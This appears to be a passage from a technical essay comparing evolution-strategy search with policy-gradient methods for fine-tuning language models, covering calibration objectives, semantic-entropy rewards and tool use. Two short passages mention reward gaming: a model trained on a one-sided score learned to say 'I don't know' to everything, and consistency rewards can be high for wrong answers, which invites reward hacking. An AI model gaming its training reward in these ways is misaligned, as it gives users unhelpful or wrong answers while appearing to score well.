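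EGGROLL, with its low-rank noise, trained the model to predict the next character of text. The population reached 1,048,576 perturbed models on a single GPU. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation at ordinary precision. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and a population of two, as in MeZO, did much worse.

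This is good evidence that search can train a network with no usable gradient, but weaker evidence that search is the best way to get an integer model. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which usually trains transformers less well than Adam. Developers can also train at normal precision and quantise afterwards. Sarkar and colleagues did something similar with a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model, which could solve no GSM8K problems after they converted it to 8-bit integers. They then used EGGROLL to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the original model's, and it could solve some of the problems again.

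Neither experiment involved preferences. If integer-only models became common, their developers would need a way to train them on preferences, and search would be a natural candidate.

### Teaching a model to know what it knows

Some objectives describe how a model behaves across several conversations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* gives an example. The researchers ask a model a trivia question. In a separate conversation, they ask whether it knows the answer to that question, and it has to reply "Yes" or "No". The score is

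R = C + A,

where C is 1 if the trivia answer is correct, and A is 1 if the model said "Yes" and was correct or said "No" and was wrong.

Both A and C are necessary. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p and says "Yes" with probability q. The average of A alone is 1 − p − q + 2pq. Its slope with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is negative when the model usually says "No", so the model gains by getting answers wrong. In the experiment with A alone, the model at first learned to reply "I don't know" to everything. Adding C changes the average to 1 − q + 2pq. Its slope with respect to p is 2q, so a wrong answer never helps. Its slope with respect to q is 2p − 1, so the model should say "Yes" when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

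The main measure of success is d′, which compares how often the model says "Yes" when it is right with how often it says "Yes" when it is wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "Yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "Yes" when wrong),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that says "Yes" 90% of the time in both cases scores 0, however accurate it is. Shares of 70% and 30% give 1.05.

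The ES runs used 32 perturbed models, 750 updates and 256 questions per update, or about 6.1 million pairs of answers. The table covers the three main Qwen2.5 models and includes GRPO runs on the two smaller ones.

| Model | d′ before | d′, GRPO | d′, ES | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 42.8% | 41.9% |
| 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 35.0% | 51.2% |
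| 7B | 0.64 | – | 0.94 | 50.4% | – | 60.7% |

The skill carried over to new facts. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned about invented events, ES training on ordinary trivia raised its d′ on those events from 0.20 to 0.65.

### Two answers as one episode

The paper's case for using ES is that backpropagation "cannot compute gradients across independent inference passes". That is true of differentiating the score directly, but a policy gradient has no need to. Let y₁ be the answer to the trivia question x₁, and y₂ the reply to the question about knowledge, x₂. The two together can count as one episode. Its probability is π(y₁ | x₁) π(y₂ | x₂), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

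∇E[R] = E[R · (∇log π(y₁ | x₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | x₂))].

The score depends only on the two texts, and each gradient comes from an ordinary backward pass in its own conversation, so no gradients need to pass between the conversations.

The GRPO results confirm that policy gradients can reach this objective, and the paper calls RL "a viable direction". ES still did better on both models and was faster, taking 3 hours 48 minutes on the smaller model, compared with 16 hours 15 minutes for GRPO. The RL runs used one learning rate, groups of only four responses and three settings of the KL penalty, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The paper also doesn't explain how GRPO divided the joint score between the two answers, which could matter a good deal.

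The model that had learned the invented events forgot nearly all of them under RL training, but its accuracy on them stayed at about 51% under ES. Most of the Countdown experiments on forgetting showed the opposite pattern.

The same treatment works for other scores that cover several answers. Sarkar and colleagues point out that EGGROLL can directly optimise Pass@K, and they describe the inability to do so as a known limitation of GRPO. Standard GRPO scores each answer separately, but a policy gradient can also treat K answers with one shared reward as a single episode. Even d′, which is not an average over episodes, is a smooth function of a few averages, so a policy gradient can estimate the slope of each average and the chain rule can combine them.

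Human preferences can easily take this form. A person might want an assistant to give consistent advice however a question is phrased, or might compare batches of responses from two models, as in Zhang and Ying's ZSPO. Policy gradients apply, but their estimates are noisier because one verdict covers many responses, so search could plausibly do better here. The GRPO comparison gives some support for this, but it used a program as the judge and only two short answers per episode.

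### Rewards read from inside the model

Qiu and colleagues suggest using ES to train a model on its own internal behaviour, such as its confidence as measured by semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers to a question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.50. They write that such training "cannot be done with RL", because sampling different tokens leaves the model's internal representations unchanged.

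Their argument does identify a real gap in the usual formula, which assumes that the reward of a given response doesn't depend on θ. If it does, the gradient has a second term:

∇E[r_θ(y)] = E[r_θ(y) ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇r_θ(y)].

The first term makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The second term changes the reward a given response receives, and a standard policy gradient omits it.

For semantic entropy, the ordinary policy gradient is exact even though it omits the second term. Suppose an outside program groups the answers by meaning, and let P(c) be the probability that an answer has meaning c. Lowering the entropy means maximising the average of log P(c), so log P(c) serves as the reward. The second term is then the average of ∇log P(c), which is Σ P(c) · ∇P(c)/P(c) = Σ ∇P(c). This is zero because the probabilities of all the meanings add up to one.

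RL researchers had already trained on this quantity. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (April 2025) introduced EMPO five months before the first version of the paper by Qiu and colleagues. EMPO gives each answer a reward equal to the probability of its meaning and passes these rewards to GRPO, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. In the example, the "Paris" answers get 0.8 and the "Lyon" answers 0.2, so their advantages are +0.5 and −2. With this reward, the second term equals the first, so leaving it out halves the gradient but doesn't change its direction. *SEED-GRPO* (2025) also uses semantic entropy in RL, to adjust the advantages.

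A reward for agreement among a model's answers can be high even when the answers are wrong. EMPO skips questions whose answers already agree closely or vary widely, partly to limit reward hacking.

The claim holds better for a reading that doesn't depend on the response. Suppose a developer wants a certain pattern of activations after the model reads a prompt but before it writes anything. Every response to that prompt then gets the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero, and all the useful information is in the second term. If the reading varies smoothly with the activations, backpropagation can compute that term without RL. If the reading comes from a rule with a threshold or from a non-differentiable program, search can still use it, though a developer could often replace the threshold with a smooth score.

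Ordinary preference training has no such second term, because people see only the text. It would have one if people also saw a measurement of the model's internals, such as a confidence meter next to each answer, and judged it together with the text.

### Models joined to programs

Sarkar and colleagues propose, as future work, using EGGROLL to train systems that combine a neural network with symbolic modules for memory or calculation, or systems in which language models interact with other agents and software. They report no such experiment.

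Policy gradients can train a model to use calculators, search engines or other language models without black-box search, provided that the model communicates with them through sampled text. Suppose a model writes "17 × 23", a calculator returns 391, and the model uses that number in its answer. The probability of the whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and the probability of the calculator's reply given the query. The calculator has no gradient, but the probability of its reply doesn't depend on the model's parameters θ, so that term disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm.

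The harder case is a program that runs between two layers of a network. For example, one layer might output a list of numbers, which the program uses to fetch the nearest entry from a database and pass it to the next layer. The fetch has no usable gradient, and because it isn't random, policy gradients have no probability to differentiate either. Search over the parameters works here without modification.

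There are gradient-based workarounds here too. The system can choose a database entry at random, using probabilities set by the first layer, so that a policy gradient can train the choice. It can blend several entries with the Gumbel-softmax. It can also add noise to the numbers that reach the program, which perturbs perhaps a few thousand outputs instead of billions of weights. All of these alter the system or add noise to it, so a developer who can't change the system has a better reason to use search.

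Preference training often involves programs, since people rate assistants that browse the web and run code. These tools almost always exchange text with the model, so policy gradients apply. The justification for DPO is less certain, because its theory does not allow for the unpredictable results a web search can return.
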